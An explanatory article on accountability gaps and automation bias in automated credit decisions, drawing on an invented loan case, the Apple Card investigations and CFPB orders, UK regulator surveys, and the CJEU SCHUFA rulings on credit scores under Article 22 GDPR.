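# Accountability gaps and over-reliance on automated decisions in financial services

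## Who takes part in an automated financial decision

Banks, lenders and insurers use software to make, or nearly make, many decisions that affect their customers, such as who gets credit, which payments to hold for checking and whose account to freeze. An automated decision is one that software produces with no human judgement, or with too little human involvement to change it. Some of this software applies fixed rules written by people, such as a minimum income for a loan, and some uses a learned model, which is a formula that a computer fitted to records of past customers. Either kind can go wrong, and the customer usually cannot tell which was used.

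Accountability is the duty of a named person or firm to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. This duty is hard to assign in finance because one decision often depends on several organisations. The licensed firm that deals with the customer buys data, scores and software from vendors, and its staff act on whatever those products output. An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and no party has to answer for it, in law or in practice.

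### One loan application

Suppose Dana Ruiz applies online to an American bank for a $15,000 loan. Ruiz, the bank and all the figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The bank first buys Ruiz's file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders and sells them. The file shows a credit card payment as 60 days late, but Ruiz paid on time and the card company posted the money to the wrong account. The bureau matches incoming records to people by fixed rules (name, address, Social Security number) and does not independently know whether the payment was late.

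A vendor's formula then turns the file into a credit score. The formula is a learned model that the vendor fitted to a very large number of old files, to rank people by how likely they were to fall behind, and has not changed since. The false late payment lowers Ruiz's score from 702 to 641. The bank receives the score and a few codes for the factors that lowered it most, but not the formula, which is a trade secret.

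The bank feeds the score, along with Ruiz's income and existing debts, into its own learned model, which estimates an 8.9% probability of default. With a correct file, the estimate would have been 6.1%. Somebody at the bank still has to choose a cut-off for lending, and this is a commercial decision. If the bank earns G on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on a default, then at a default probability of p it makes money on average as long as (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). With G at $1,000 and L at $11,500, the break-even point is 1,000/12,500, or 8%. A bank that wanted to grow could raise the cut-off to 9% without changing the model.

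The bank approves everyone below 8%, refuses everyone above 10%, and sends the applications in between to an underwriter, an employee who reviews them. This makes the underwriter a human in the loop, a person who must approve the system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. For this application, the screen shows 8.9%, the vendor's codes and a recommendation to refuse. To override the recommendation, the underwriter must write a justification, and each month the underwriter's manager receives a count of overrides that ended in default. No one counts the applicants the underwriter refused who would have repaid, because the bank never learns how those loans would have gone. With forty more applications in the queue, the underwriter confirms the refusal.

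Ruiz then receives an adverse action notice, a letter in which US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. This one cites a late payment to another creditor. The letter must also name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision. To correct the error, Ruiz must dispute the record, wait for the correction and apply again.

| Step | Who built it | Who can change it | Who can see inside it | Who answers to Ruiz |
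|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau file | The bureau, from creditors' reports | The bureau and the card company | The bureau; Ruiz, on request | The bureau, for the record but not for the refusal |
| Credit score | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The bank, which passes on the score and the main factors |
| Bank's model and cut-off | The bank's data scientists and credit managers | The same people, with internal approval | The bank | The bank |
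| Underwriter's screen | A software vendor, to the bank's settings | The bank's managers | The bank's managers; the underwriter sees only results | The bank |
| Refusal letter | The bank's compliance staff | The same staff | The bank; Ruiz sees the stated reasons | The bank |

The bank is therefore accountable for the refusal, even though the fault is in the only row where the bank cannot change anything or check it against the facts.

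### Cause, liability and accountability

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility", including causal responsibility and liability. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) builds on that list. Anyone whose conduct contributed to an outcome is causally responsible for it. In Ruiz's case, that means first the card company, then everyone who passed the error along.

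Legal liability falls on those the law can require to pay or can penalize, usually a much smaller group than those who take part in the decision. A US credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate, so a wrong entry does not by itself mean the bureau broke the law. A lender that refuses credit because of a wrong file has generally broken no rule if it reports its reasons honestly. Other legal systems divide the duties differently. The EU AI Act, for instance, places separate duties on the makers and users of credit-scoring systems.

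Accountability requires both an explanation and consequences. The bank gives Ruiz the explanation it owes, but that explanation is accurate only about the file, not about Ruiz, and the bank bears no consequence for it. Ruiz can dispute the record, so the gap is not complete. But Ruiz has to start the process, which goes through companies that had no part in the bank's review or its choice of cut-off.

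### Three lines of defence

The bank divides responsibility for catching errors among three "lines of defence". The first line is the business itself, here the consumer lending department, which sets the cut-off, employs the underwriter and is accountable for the results. Risk management and compliance form the second line. They write the policies and run model risk management, which involves testing, approving, monitoring and documenting the bank's quantitative models. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two did their work. It reports to the board so that the managers it examines cannot influence it.

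The second line can hold back the use of AI. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers roundtables the Bank of England held with firms in late 2025, reports that cautious second-line risk functions and traditional model validation methods were slowing its deployment.

All three lines could still do their jobs properly and miss what happened to Ruiz. Validators test whether the bank's model predicts default across thousands of past loans, and late payments do predict default on average. Auditors who sample refused applications would find that the underwriter recorded a decision and that the letter went out on time with a reason matching the file. Because these checks cover the process and the average case, they miss a single false record, and might miss a thousand if they were spread thinly enough.

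### Automation bias

That leaves the underwriter as the last person who could have noticed the mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss problems the machine failed to flag. Psychologists call the first form, following wrong advice, an error of commission. The underwriter would have made this error if Ruiz had uploaded bank statements showing the card payment leaving on time and the underwriter had confirmed the refusal without opening them. The second form is an error of omission, such as assuming a forged payslip is genuine because the system gave no fraud warning.

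Some failures to catch an error have causes other than bias. If the screen has no link to the bank statements, even a perfectly attentive underwriter would refuse Ruiz, and the failure belongs to whoever designed the screen. Incentives can also lead underwriters to go along with the software. The manager's monthly count includes overrides that turn out wrong but not recommendations that were wrongly followed, so following the software can be a sensible way to keep a job. Experimenters have to separate bias from these other causes to measure how large it is.

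### The responsibility gap

In 2004, well before lenders adopted the current generation of AI, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that some machines would leave nobody who could justly be held responsible for what they did. The argument assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Matthias gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

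This arrangement fails when a machine goes on learning while in use. Its rules change after it leaves the factory, in response to surroundings that the manufacturer cannot foresee, so the operator cannot learn from a manual what to expect. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes in order to work. Matthias concluded that neither the manufacturer nor the operator then has enough control to be blamed fairly. Matthias also considered the objection that a human expert should verify each result, but if there were enough experts to do that, nobody would need the machine. The same applies to lending, where banks adopted scoring largely to avoid having someone study every file.

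Matthias's central case seems to be rare in finance, though. Lenders typically train a model, test it, and run it unchanged until the next version. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), automation with "dynamic" models made up 2% of AI applications. If "dynamic" means that the model keeps adjusting itself in use, the other 98% fall outside the strictest version of the argument. A bank can run an unchanging model on many past cases and learn roughly how often it errs. Matthias also anticipated this objection, and replied that a statistical fact cannot rule out a particular error and so does not help to assign responsibility. That looks too strong for lending, because a bank that sets a cut-off has a fair amount of control: it has chosen a rate of error and expects to profit from it.

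Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object on other grounds. They argue that learning machines did not create the gap, because bureaucracies and corporations had long produced outcomes for which no individual was to blame, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. AI adds new versions of this problem, and its opacity makes it harder to show that any one person intended, foresaw or controlled the result. They also argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability. The others are people's declining ability to explain their conduct to one another, citizens' inability to get explanations from public agencies, and designers and users lacking the awareness or motivation to prevent harm.

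Ruiz's case supports them. No system in that chain learned anything after its release, and the first mistake was a misposted payment, yet it would be hard to name a culpable person at the bank. If learning were what made blame hard to assign, a regulator could restrict only the systems that learn in use. But if the cause is the number of organisations involved, somebody has to divide the duties among them, whatever the software. If responsibility stays unclear, people who can count on escaping blame have less reason to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. A later book chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues however that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem.

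### The moral crumple zone

When an automated decision goes wrong, the blame may fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with the media coverage of them, and found that people were held responsible even though they had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises the idea, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technological system by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by intention.

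The idea is a warning about the phrase "human in the loop". The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, an account of a talk by Elish, describes the phrase as an assurance that human judgement can always override the automation, whereas control is more complicated in practice. Ruiz's underwriter fits the description well. If Ruiz complained, the bank's log would show a named employee confirming the refusal but not the forty applications in the queue, and a manager might well conclude that the employee should have looked harder.

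Elish's idea of the crumple zone may not fully apply to finance, because Elish's cases were accidents that made the news, and a refused loan rarely does. The letter to Ruiz carries the bank's name, not the underwriter's, and the regulator's powers apply first to the licensed firm. Public blame may therefore fall more often on the firm, or on nobody, than on the underwriter. But outsiders cannot see the underwriter's next performance review, where the crumple zone may work just as Elish describes.

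### What UK firms report

Surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA, run every two years since 2022, give some evidence of how closely real UK firms resemble Ruiz's bank. The regulators published the latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, and that 86% of respondents used AI. The figure was 75% in 2024, when 118 firms answered, and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution against reading much into the rise, because the respondents and the scope changed between editions. Participation was also voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted when the survey opened, and firms that use AI may have been more willing to take part.

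Vendors supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. An error would matter most in the systems that firms rated as highly material, about 7% of the total. This rating reflects factors such as the number of customers affected and the system's weight in business decisions. Vendors supplied 53% of these systems, up from 35% in 2024.

Firms understand the AI systems they buy much less well than those they build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems and 77% claimed it for their own, while 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Applying model risk management to vendors' models was a difficulty for 54%. In the 2024 edition of the survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI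 they used and 34% reported a complete one, a result the regulators attributed largely to third-party models. The wording differs too much between the two editions to establish a trend, but both suggest that firms have a limited understanding of third-party AI. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle for direct oversight as critical third parties, but Wraight notes that regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence on all their suppliers.

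The 2024 edition found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, with human oversight intended for critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The 2026 figures on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with limited human direction, count firms, not uses. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to let agents do such things as initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year. The low figures for full autonomy are less reassuring than they look, because a decision like Ruiz's refusal, which an underwriter confirmed, would not count as fully autonomous.

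The 2024 survey also asked firms whom they held accountable for AI and its outputs, and allowed more than one answer. Executive leadership was the most common answer, at 72%, followed by developers and data scientists at 64% and the business staff who use the systems at 57%. The Bank of England reports that most firms named three or more accountable persons or bodies, so it is unclear which of them would have to explain a particular refusal to a customer.

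## How Apple and Goldman Sachs divided the Apple Card

Holders of the Apple Card, a US credit card, saw Apple's name and used Apple's screens. Goldman Sachs Bank USA, which lent the money, was less visible to them. Dana Ruiz, by contrast, dealt with the bank and never with the companies that supplied its data and scores.

Apple and Goldman Sachs agreed on the division of work in December 2017 and launched the card on 20 August 2019. According to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman, Apple designed the screens on which customers managed their accounts and disputed charges, and developed the advertisements. Goldman agreed to lend the money and investigate the disputes. Goldman also set the credit policy, decided each application and managed customer service, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report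 on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Advertisements, however, described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank".

Apple wanted to expand in financial services but controlled no bank, and Goldman had little experience of consumer lending (*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*). Barclays, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony, all more experienced lenders, had declined Apple's proposal because they thought the terms financially risky, according to PPC Land (2026), which cites CNBC.

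The Apple Card led to two investigations. The first concerned Goldman's statistical model for judging applicants. The second concerned the forms, message routing and office procedures used for billing disputes, and none of the CFPB's findings about disputes depends on a model trained on data.

### Complaints about credit limits

On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where the law treats most of what spouses acquire during a marriage as belonging to both. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, then reported a tenfold difference between his own limit and his wife's.

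In *About the Apple Card*, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote that when she asked for a reason, staff told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score". By her account, she had a higher credit score than David, no debts and no late payments. A manager who knew about the tweets later raised her limit to match his, again without any real explanation.

People disagreed about which company to blame. As Telford (2019) reported in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*, David wrote of "Apple's black box algorithm", although Goldman made the credit decisions. Wozniak noted that some people blamed Goldman, but he thought Apple should share the responsibility because it had attached itself so closely to the card. Goldman replied that it assessed each applicant individually and did not consider gender. It also offered to re-evaluate credit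 lines, using additional information from the customer if necessary, according to MacRumors (2019).

### The New York investigation

New York's financial regulator announced an investigation two days after the first tweets and published its results in March 2021. It looked for two kinds of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex in a lending decision, and disparate impact, which is unequal results for a protected group from a rule that appears neutral.

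To look for disparate treatment, the department read several thousand pages of records from both companies and interviewed witnesses and complainants. It found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman judged women and men by different standards. For disparate impact, it ran a regression analysis on Goldman's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the launch to the first complaints. In its simplest form, such an analysis fits an equation like this one to the data:

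limit = a + b₁ × (credit score) + b₂ × (income) + … + c × (1 if the applicant is a woman, 0 if not)

The number c is the gap between a woman and a man who match on everything else in the equation. The department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and concluded that the data showed no violation of fair lending law. It did not publish the value of c or a list of the characteristics it held equal, so outsiders cannot tell how small a gap the test would have detected.

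The department also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. Goldman could explain every decision, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms, but the law does not require this. Spouses often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them had signed the mortgage. The card made such differences easier to notice because it did not allow authorised users, people who may spend on someone else's account. A spouse who wanted a card therefore had to apply alone.

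### What the finding clears

The department cleared Goldman of unlawful discrimination against women in its New York lending decisions over roughly the first three months, but it did not find that women and men received the same limits on average. Suppose a lender gives $20,000 to everyone who has a mortgage and $5,000 to everyone else, and that 80% of husbands but only 40% of wives have one. The husbands' limits then average $17,000 and the wives' $11,000, yet with mortgages in the equation, c is exactly zero. The department acknowledged this problem, writing that lenders may lawfully consider income and credit history even though both often reflect a long history of discrimination. It also warned against reading its result as proof that access to credit was equal.

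The report also does not fully explain the original complaint. A short credit history might account for a low limit despite a high score, but the department did not publish the reasons for individual decisions. Goldman reviewed the files of Jamie Heinemeier Hansson and Wozniak's wife again and, within days, raised their limits to match their husbands'. The second review may have used facts that the model did not have, or Goldman may have given way to the publicity, in which case a less prominent customer with the same record would have kept the lower limit.

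The department criticized the card's transparency and customer service. Lenders must send an adverse action notice to applicants they refuse, but not to customers they give a low limit. Goldman also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped within days of the complaints. The department thought Goldman had been unprepared for results that would surprise applicants, and that internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a particular date had made this worse.

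The "black box" complaint was therefore only partly right. Goldman could explain its decisions when a regulator asked, but the customers who complained had not been able to get an explanation. A simpler model would not have helped if customer service staff still had no explanation to give them.

The report came with no penalty. By then Apple's website listed the kinds of data Goldman used, and the companies had started a programme to help rejected applicants improve their credit. More than 70,000 people had enrolled, and nearly 5,000 of them had received a card. Apple's page *How your Apple Card application is evaluated* now names Goldman as the company that makes the credit decisions.

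Apple did contribute to some of those decisions. In the months after the launch, applicants with little or no credit history whom Goldman would otherwise have refused could let Apple share their record of buying Apple devices. Goldman capped credit limits at $2,500 for those it approved this way. It ended the scheme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate. The New York State Department of Financial Services found no violation in the scheme.

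### How billing disputes got lost

On 23 October 2024 the CFPB issued separate orders against Apple and Goldman over the handling of disputed charges, among other things. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple describes how customers disputed a wrong charge. The customer opened Apple's Wallet app, selected the transaction and tapped "Report an Issue". After the customer chose a type of problem on a short form, Apple's Messages app opened with a prewritten message. The customer pressed send, and Apple was supposed to pass the dispute to Goldman.

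On 25 June 2020 Apple began sending customers who reported certain types of problem a link to a second form, with the message "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction." If the customer did not complete the form, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman, and neither company investigated it or contacted the customer again. Tens of thousands of disputes never reached Goldman for this reason up to at least July 2021.

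A customer could easily have thought the first message was enough. Goldman's customer agreement said cardholders could report billing errors through Messages, so the first message could legally count as a formal notice, which obliges a lender to act. But Apple's software treated that message as unfinished and nothing reached Goldman, so Goldman's staff saw no overdue case.

Goldman also mishandled many of the disputes that did reach it. A lender must acknowledge a billing error notice within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The CFPB found that between August 2019 and at least December 2021, Goldman was late in sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgments and about 145,000 letters giving the outcome. In tens of thousands of cases where customers reported unauthorised use of their card, Goldman held them liable without first making a reasonable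 investigation. It also reported hundreds of customers to credit bureaus over amounts that were still in dispute, so other lenders could see false marks like those that hurt Ruiz. The CFPB attributed these failures to Goldman's technology, internal processes and staff, but did not say how much each contributed.

### The price of a late launch

The contract set a target launch date of 1 March 2019 and allowed Apple to seek $25 million from Goldman for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. Before the launch, Goldman's board heard that timelines were tight, that customer numbers might grow unusually fast and that the bank was outsourcing a customer contact centre on a large scale for the first time. On 16 August, four days before the launch, the board received the results of an outside assessment of whether the card was ready.

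Chopra told reporters that the board had heard about the problems and went ahead anyway because of the delay clause. The evidence in the order is more mixed. The 16 August presentation described the disputes system as "not fully ready" but also told the board there were "no significant impediments to launch". The CFPB found that the clause encouraged an early launch, but it cited no record of directors considering the clause.

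The dates suggest some pressure. The card launched 172 days after the target date. If Goldman was responsible for the whole delay, a second 90-day period would have ended on 28 August, eight days after the launch. The CFPB did not say who had caused the delay or whether Apple ever claimed the money.

The sums involved also favoured launching. The CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million in redress, for a total of at least $64.8 million. If waiting meant a certain payment of $25 million, launching had the lower expected cost as long as the chance of having to pay $64.8 million was below about 39% (25/64.8). This comparison leaves out the income lost by waiting, which would further favour launching, and the damage to Goldman's reputation, which would count against it. It also assumes that 90 days would have been enough to repair the system, which is doubtful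 because the mistakes went on for more than two years. The contract set a definite payment for delay but, as far as the CFPB's account shows, none for launching before the system was ready.

### How the CFPB split the liability

As the lender and card issuer, Goldman was directly subject to the Truth in Lending Act, the US law that governs billing disputes. Apple was neither the lender nor the issuer, but the CFPB asserted authority over it as a "service provider", a company that provides a material service to a financial firm and, in Apple's case, takes part in designing and operating the product. Federal law prohibits both service providers and the firms they serve from engaging in unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

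The orders also covered Apple Card Monthly Installments, an interest-free way to pay for Apple devices that began in December 2019. Apple's advertisements and checkout pages led customers to expect automatic enrolment, but they had to choose the plan themselves. Until at least July 2020, the option did not appear in browsers other than Apple's Safari. Thousands complained of interest they had not expected to pay. Apple had designed the pages, but the contract required Goldman to check that they complied with the law before use, so the CFPB held both companies liable.

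| Failure | Who had the task | Finding against Goldman | Finding against Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes not passed on | Apple | None | Unfair practice |
| Disputes answered late or poorly investigated | Goldman | Breach of the Truth in Lending Act; unfair delay | None |
| Misleading instalment offers | Apple designed them; Goldman reviewed them | Deceptive practice | Deceptive practice |
| Instalment option missing in some browsers | Apple | None | Abusive practice |
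| Refunds credited to the wrong balance | Goldman | Deceptive practice | None |
| Amount ordered | | $45 million penalty, at least $19.8 million redress | $25 million penalty |

Each company was thus liable for the tasks it performed, and both were liable for the task they shared. US supervisors' guidance already made banks responsible for work they give to third parties, but in this case Apple, the third party, was liable too. Each order also barred the company from accepting any reimbursement for its penalty, so neither partner could use the contract to pass the cost to the other.

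The split worked less well for customers whose disputes Apple had lost before they reached Goldman. For these customers, the CFPB's order against Apple required no refunds, only that Apple help the CFPB identify them and calculate their losses. The order against Goldman provided redress for disputes that Goldman's system had handled. Apple's penalty went into a CFPB fund that can compensate victims, but the order did not guarantee these customers any of that money.

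The CFPB's order against Goldman required the bank to credit the full disputed amount, whatever the merits of the dispute, if it failed to acknowledge a billing error notice on time. Goldman also had to give the CFPB a compliance plan at least 90 days before offering any new credit card that it would issue and service itself.

Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. PYMNTS's *CFPB Orders Apple, Goldman Sachs to Pay $90 Million Over Apple Card Violations* includes their responses. Goldman said it had worked diligently on "certain technological and operational challenges" after the launch and had already dealt with the affected customers. Apple called the problems inadvertent and said it had worked with Goldman to fix them quickly, but strongly disagreed with the CFPB's account of its conduct.

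### The card since 2024

Apple's order was due to last at least five years, but the CFPB, under new leadership, ended it after eleven months, on 22 September 2025. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) notes that Apple had paid its penalty, and waives any alleged failure to comply with the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025) describes the decision as one of a string of early terminations. The termination meant Apple no longer had to test major changes to its handling of disputes before introducing them, a safeguard aimed at mistakes like the second form. Goldman's order was still open then, according to Banking Dive, and the CFPB's page for its *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* case showed no termination as of July 2026.

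On 7 January 2026 Chase (2026), the consumer bank of JPMorgan Chase, announced that it would take over the card and more than $20 billion of balances from Goldman in about 24 months, subject to regulatory approval. Goldman Sachs (2026) expected writing down the loans and ending the contract to reduce its revenue by $2.26 billion, more than offset by the release of $2.48 billion it had set aside for loan losses. Card portfolios usually sell at a premium, but Goldman is selling this one at a discount of over $1 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Payments Dive. iClarified (2026), citing the same newspaper, attributes the discount to high rates of late payment and to lending to riskier borrowers. The sale price suggests that lending too much cost Goldman more than the overly low credit offers that customers complained about in 2019.

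In mid-November 2026 Chase was still preparing for the handover, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave*. If Goldman's order is still in force at the handover, Chase will have to agree in writing to comply with the provisions that apply to it. Those provisions do not include the automatic credit for a missed acknowledgment, because the CFPB excluded Goldman's successors from that duty.

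## The SCHUFA rulings on credit scores as decisions

The CFPB could divide liability between Apple and Goldman Sachs because it could tell which company had performed which task. When a loan was refused in Germany, however, the credit bureau said it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The lender had made it, but lenders generally do not know how a bureau calculates its scores. Nobody was therefore both able and obliged to explain the refusal to the applicant.

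Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed part of this gap. In December 2023, the court ruled that a credit bureau's score is itself a decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough. In February 2025, it ruled on the explanation a company then owes the person it scored. Both rulings apply to fixed rules as well as learned models, because the law refers only to automated processing.

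### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

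Article 15 also gives people the right to ask a controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counts as the decision, the bureau does not have to provide this information, and the lender cannot, because it does not have it.

### The refusal that reached the Court

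SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. It scores people statistically, assuming that a person will behave as others with similar characteristics have. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong.

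SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA objected that it had already given OQ enough information and had erased the score, but the CJEU answered the question anyway.

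### How a score became a decision

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says a decision may include "a measure". The court concluded that the word could cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

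The Court dealt with the second condition in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Court therefore looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the bank handled it afterwards.

The bank's conduct mattered for the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU held that such a score affects the applicant significantly. Its formal answer was that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

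The Court also relied on the purpose of the law. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

### What the bureau now has to do

The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. A bureau whose scores meet the test therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it calculates them. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, also say that the bureau must comply with Article 22.

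If a national law provides the exception, it must require the bureau to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. People must also be able to reach a human at the bureau and challenge the score. That employee could correct the score but not grant the loan, so an applicant whose challenge succeeds still has to return to the bank.

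The ruling did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The only German provision that might have authorised it, Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, regulated the use of scores but not their creation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that if the provision was incompatible, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would be breaching the prohibition.

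The bank still has its own duties. If its software refuses an applicant without human involvement, that refusal can also fall under Article 22. A single loan application can therefore involve two automated decisions, with a different company accountable for each.

### Evidence that a bank draws strongly on a score

The CJEU did not define "strongly". The Wiesbaden court had already assumed strong reliance in its question, so the judges did not have to weigh conflicting evidence about it. In a disputed case, a court would need to know how the bank makes its decisions in practice. The CJEU did not list the relevant facts, but its reasoning suggests some.

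| Evidence | Suggests strong reliance | Suggests weaker reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after a low score | The bank refuses nearly everyone | The bank lends to a substantial share |
| Applicants just above and just below the cut-off | Refusals jump at the cut-off | The refusal rates are close |
| When staff see the score | At the start, with a recommendation | After recording their own view |
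| What staff can consult | Little besides the score | Payslips and bank statements, with time to read them |
| Written reasons for refusals | They repeat the score | They cite facts that the score leaves out |
| Power to depart from the score | A manager must approve, or counts only the mistakes | Staff may lend on their own authority |

The bank holds most of this evidence, although the duties fall on the bureau. The same score might count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another, and the bureau may not know which applies. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to show that they process data lawfully, so a cautious bureau would ask its customers how they use the score or assume that they rely on it strongly.

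### Two banks compared

Suppose two banks, Alder and Birch, each receive 10,000 loan applications, 1,000 of them from people with low scores. Under each bank's guidelines, staff should refuse those 1,000 and lend to everyone else. Staff depart from the score in 2% of cases at Alder and in 30% at Birch.

If the departures are spread evenly, Alder lends to 20 of the low scorers and refuses 980, while Birch lends to 300 and refuses 700. A refusal rate of 98% fits the phrase "almost all cases", so a court would probably find that Alder draws strongly on the score. Birch's 70% is harder to describe that way. But the law sets no percentage, and other evidence could change the result for either bank.

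The overall rates can also mislead. Alder's 2% is 200 departures. If all of them were loans to people with low scores, Alder would refuse only 800 of its 1,000 low-scoring applicants. Birch's 30% is 3,000 departures. If all of those were refusals of people with good scores, perhaps because their incomes were too low, Birch would refuse every applicant with a low score. Birch would then be the bank that draws strongly on a low score, even though its staff depart from the scores fifteen times as often. Since the CJEU's reasoning depended on what happens after an insufficient score, a court should ask for the rate of departures among low scorers.

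Agreement with the score does not prove reliance on it either. Alder's underwriters might study each applicant's payslips and record a view before they see the score, then agree with the score 98% of the time because the payslips support the same decision. Comparing applicants just below and just above the cut-off would help show whether the underwriters rely on the score, because these applicants differ little in other ways. A bank that refuses 95% of those just below the cut-off and 10% of those just above it is clearly acting on the score.

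Birch's average might also combine two groups. All 300 of its loans to low scorers could go to existing customers under a special rule, while new customers with low scores never get a loan. It is unclear whether a refused new customer could rely on that pattern. The CJEU used evidence about bank lending in general, but its formal answer refers to the lender's relationship with "that person", so a court could look at how the bank treats applicants like the complainant.

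If Dana Ruiz's bank had been in the EU, it would have been even harder to classify, because the vendor's score was only one input to the bank's own model. Ruiz lost automatic approval because of the lower score, but the same drop might have made no difference for an applicant with a higher income. The CJEU did not say whether a score that is decisive only in some cases counts as a decision.

### The token reviewer

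*CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, points out that the word "solely" in Article 22 has long been a concern. A bank could employ someone to approve every automated refusal after a few seconds, then argue that a human had taken part in the decision.

The 2023 ruling weakens this argument for scores that a bank buys. If the score is the decision, the automated step is complete before anyone at the bank opens the file. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because the people involved almost always followed the score. On this reading, a reviewer who never disagrees with the score is evidence of strong reliance on it. That seems right, although the CJEU did not examine the work of any bank's reviewers, so no bank has yet had to defend such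 an arrangement there.

Two ways around the rule remain. A bureau could contractually require its customers not to refuse anyone on the score alone. The clause would be little evidence of what underwriters do, but the bureau could cite it if challenged. A bank could also score its own applicants and argue that the CJEU's reasoning does not apply to it, because the court was concerned about a gap that arises when three parties are involved.

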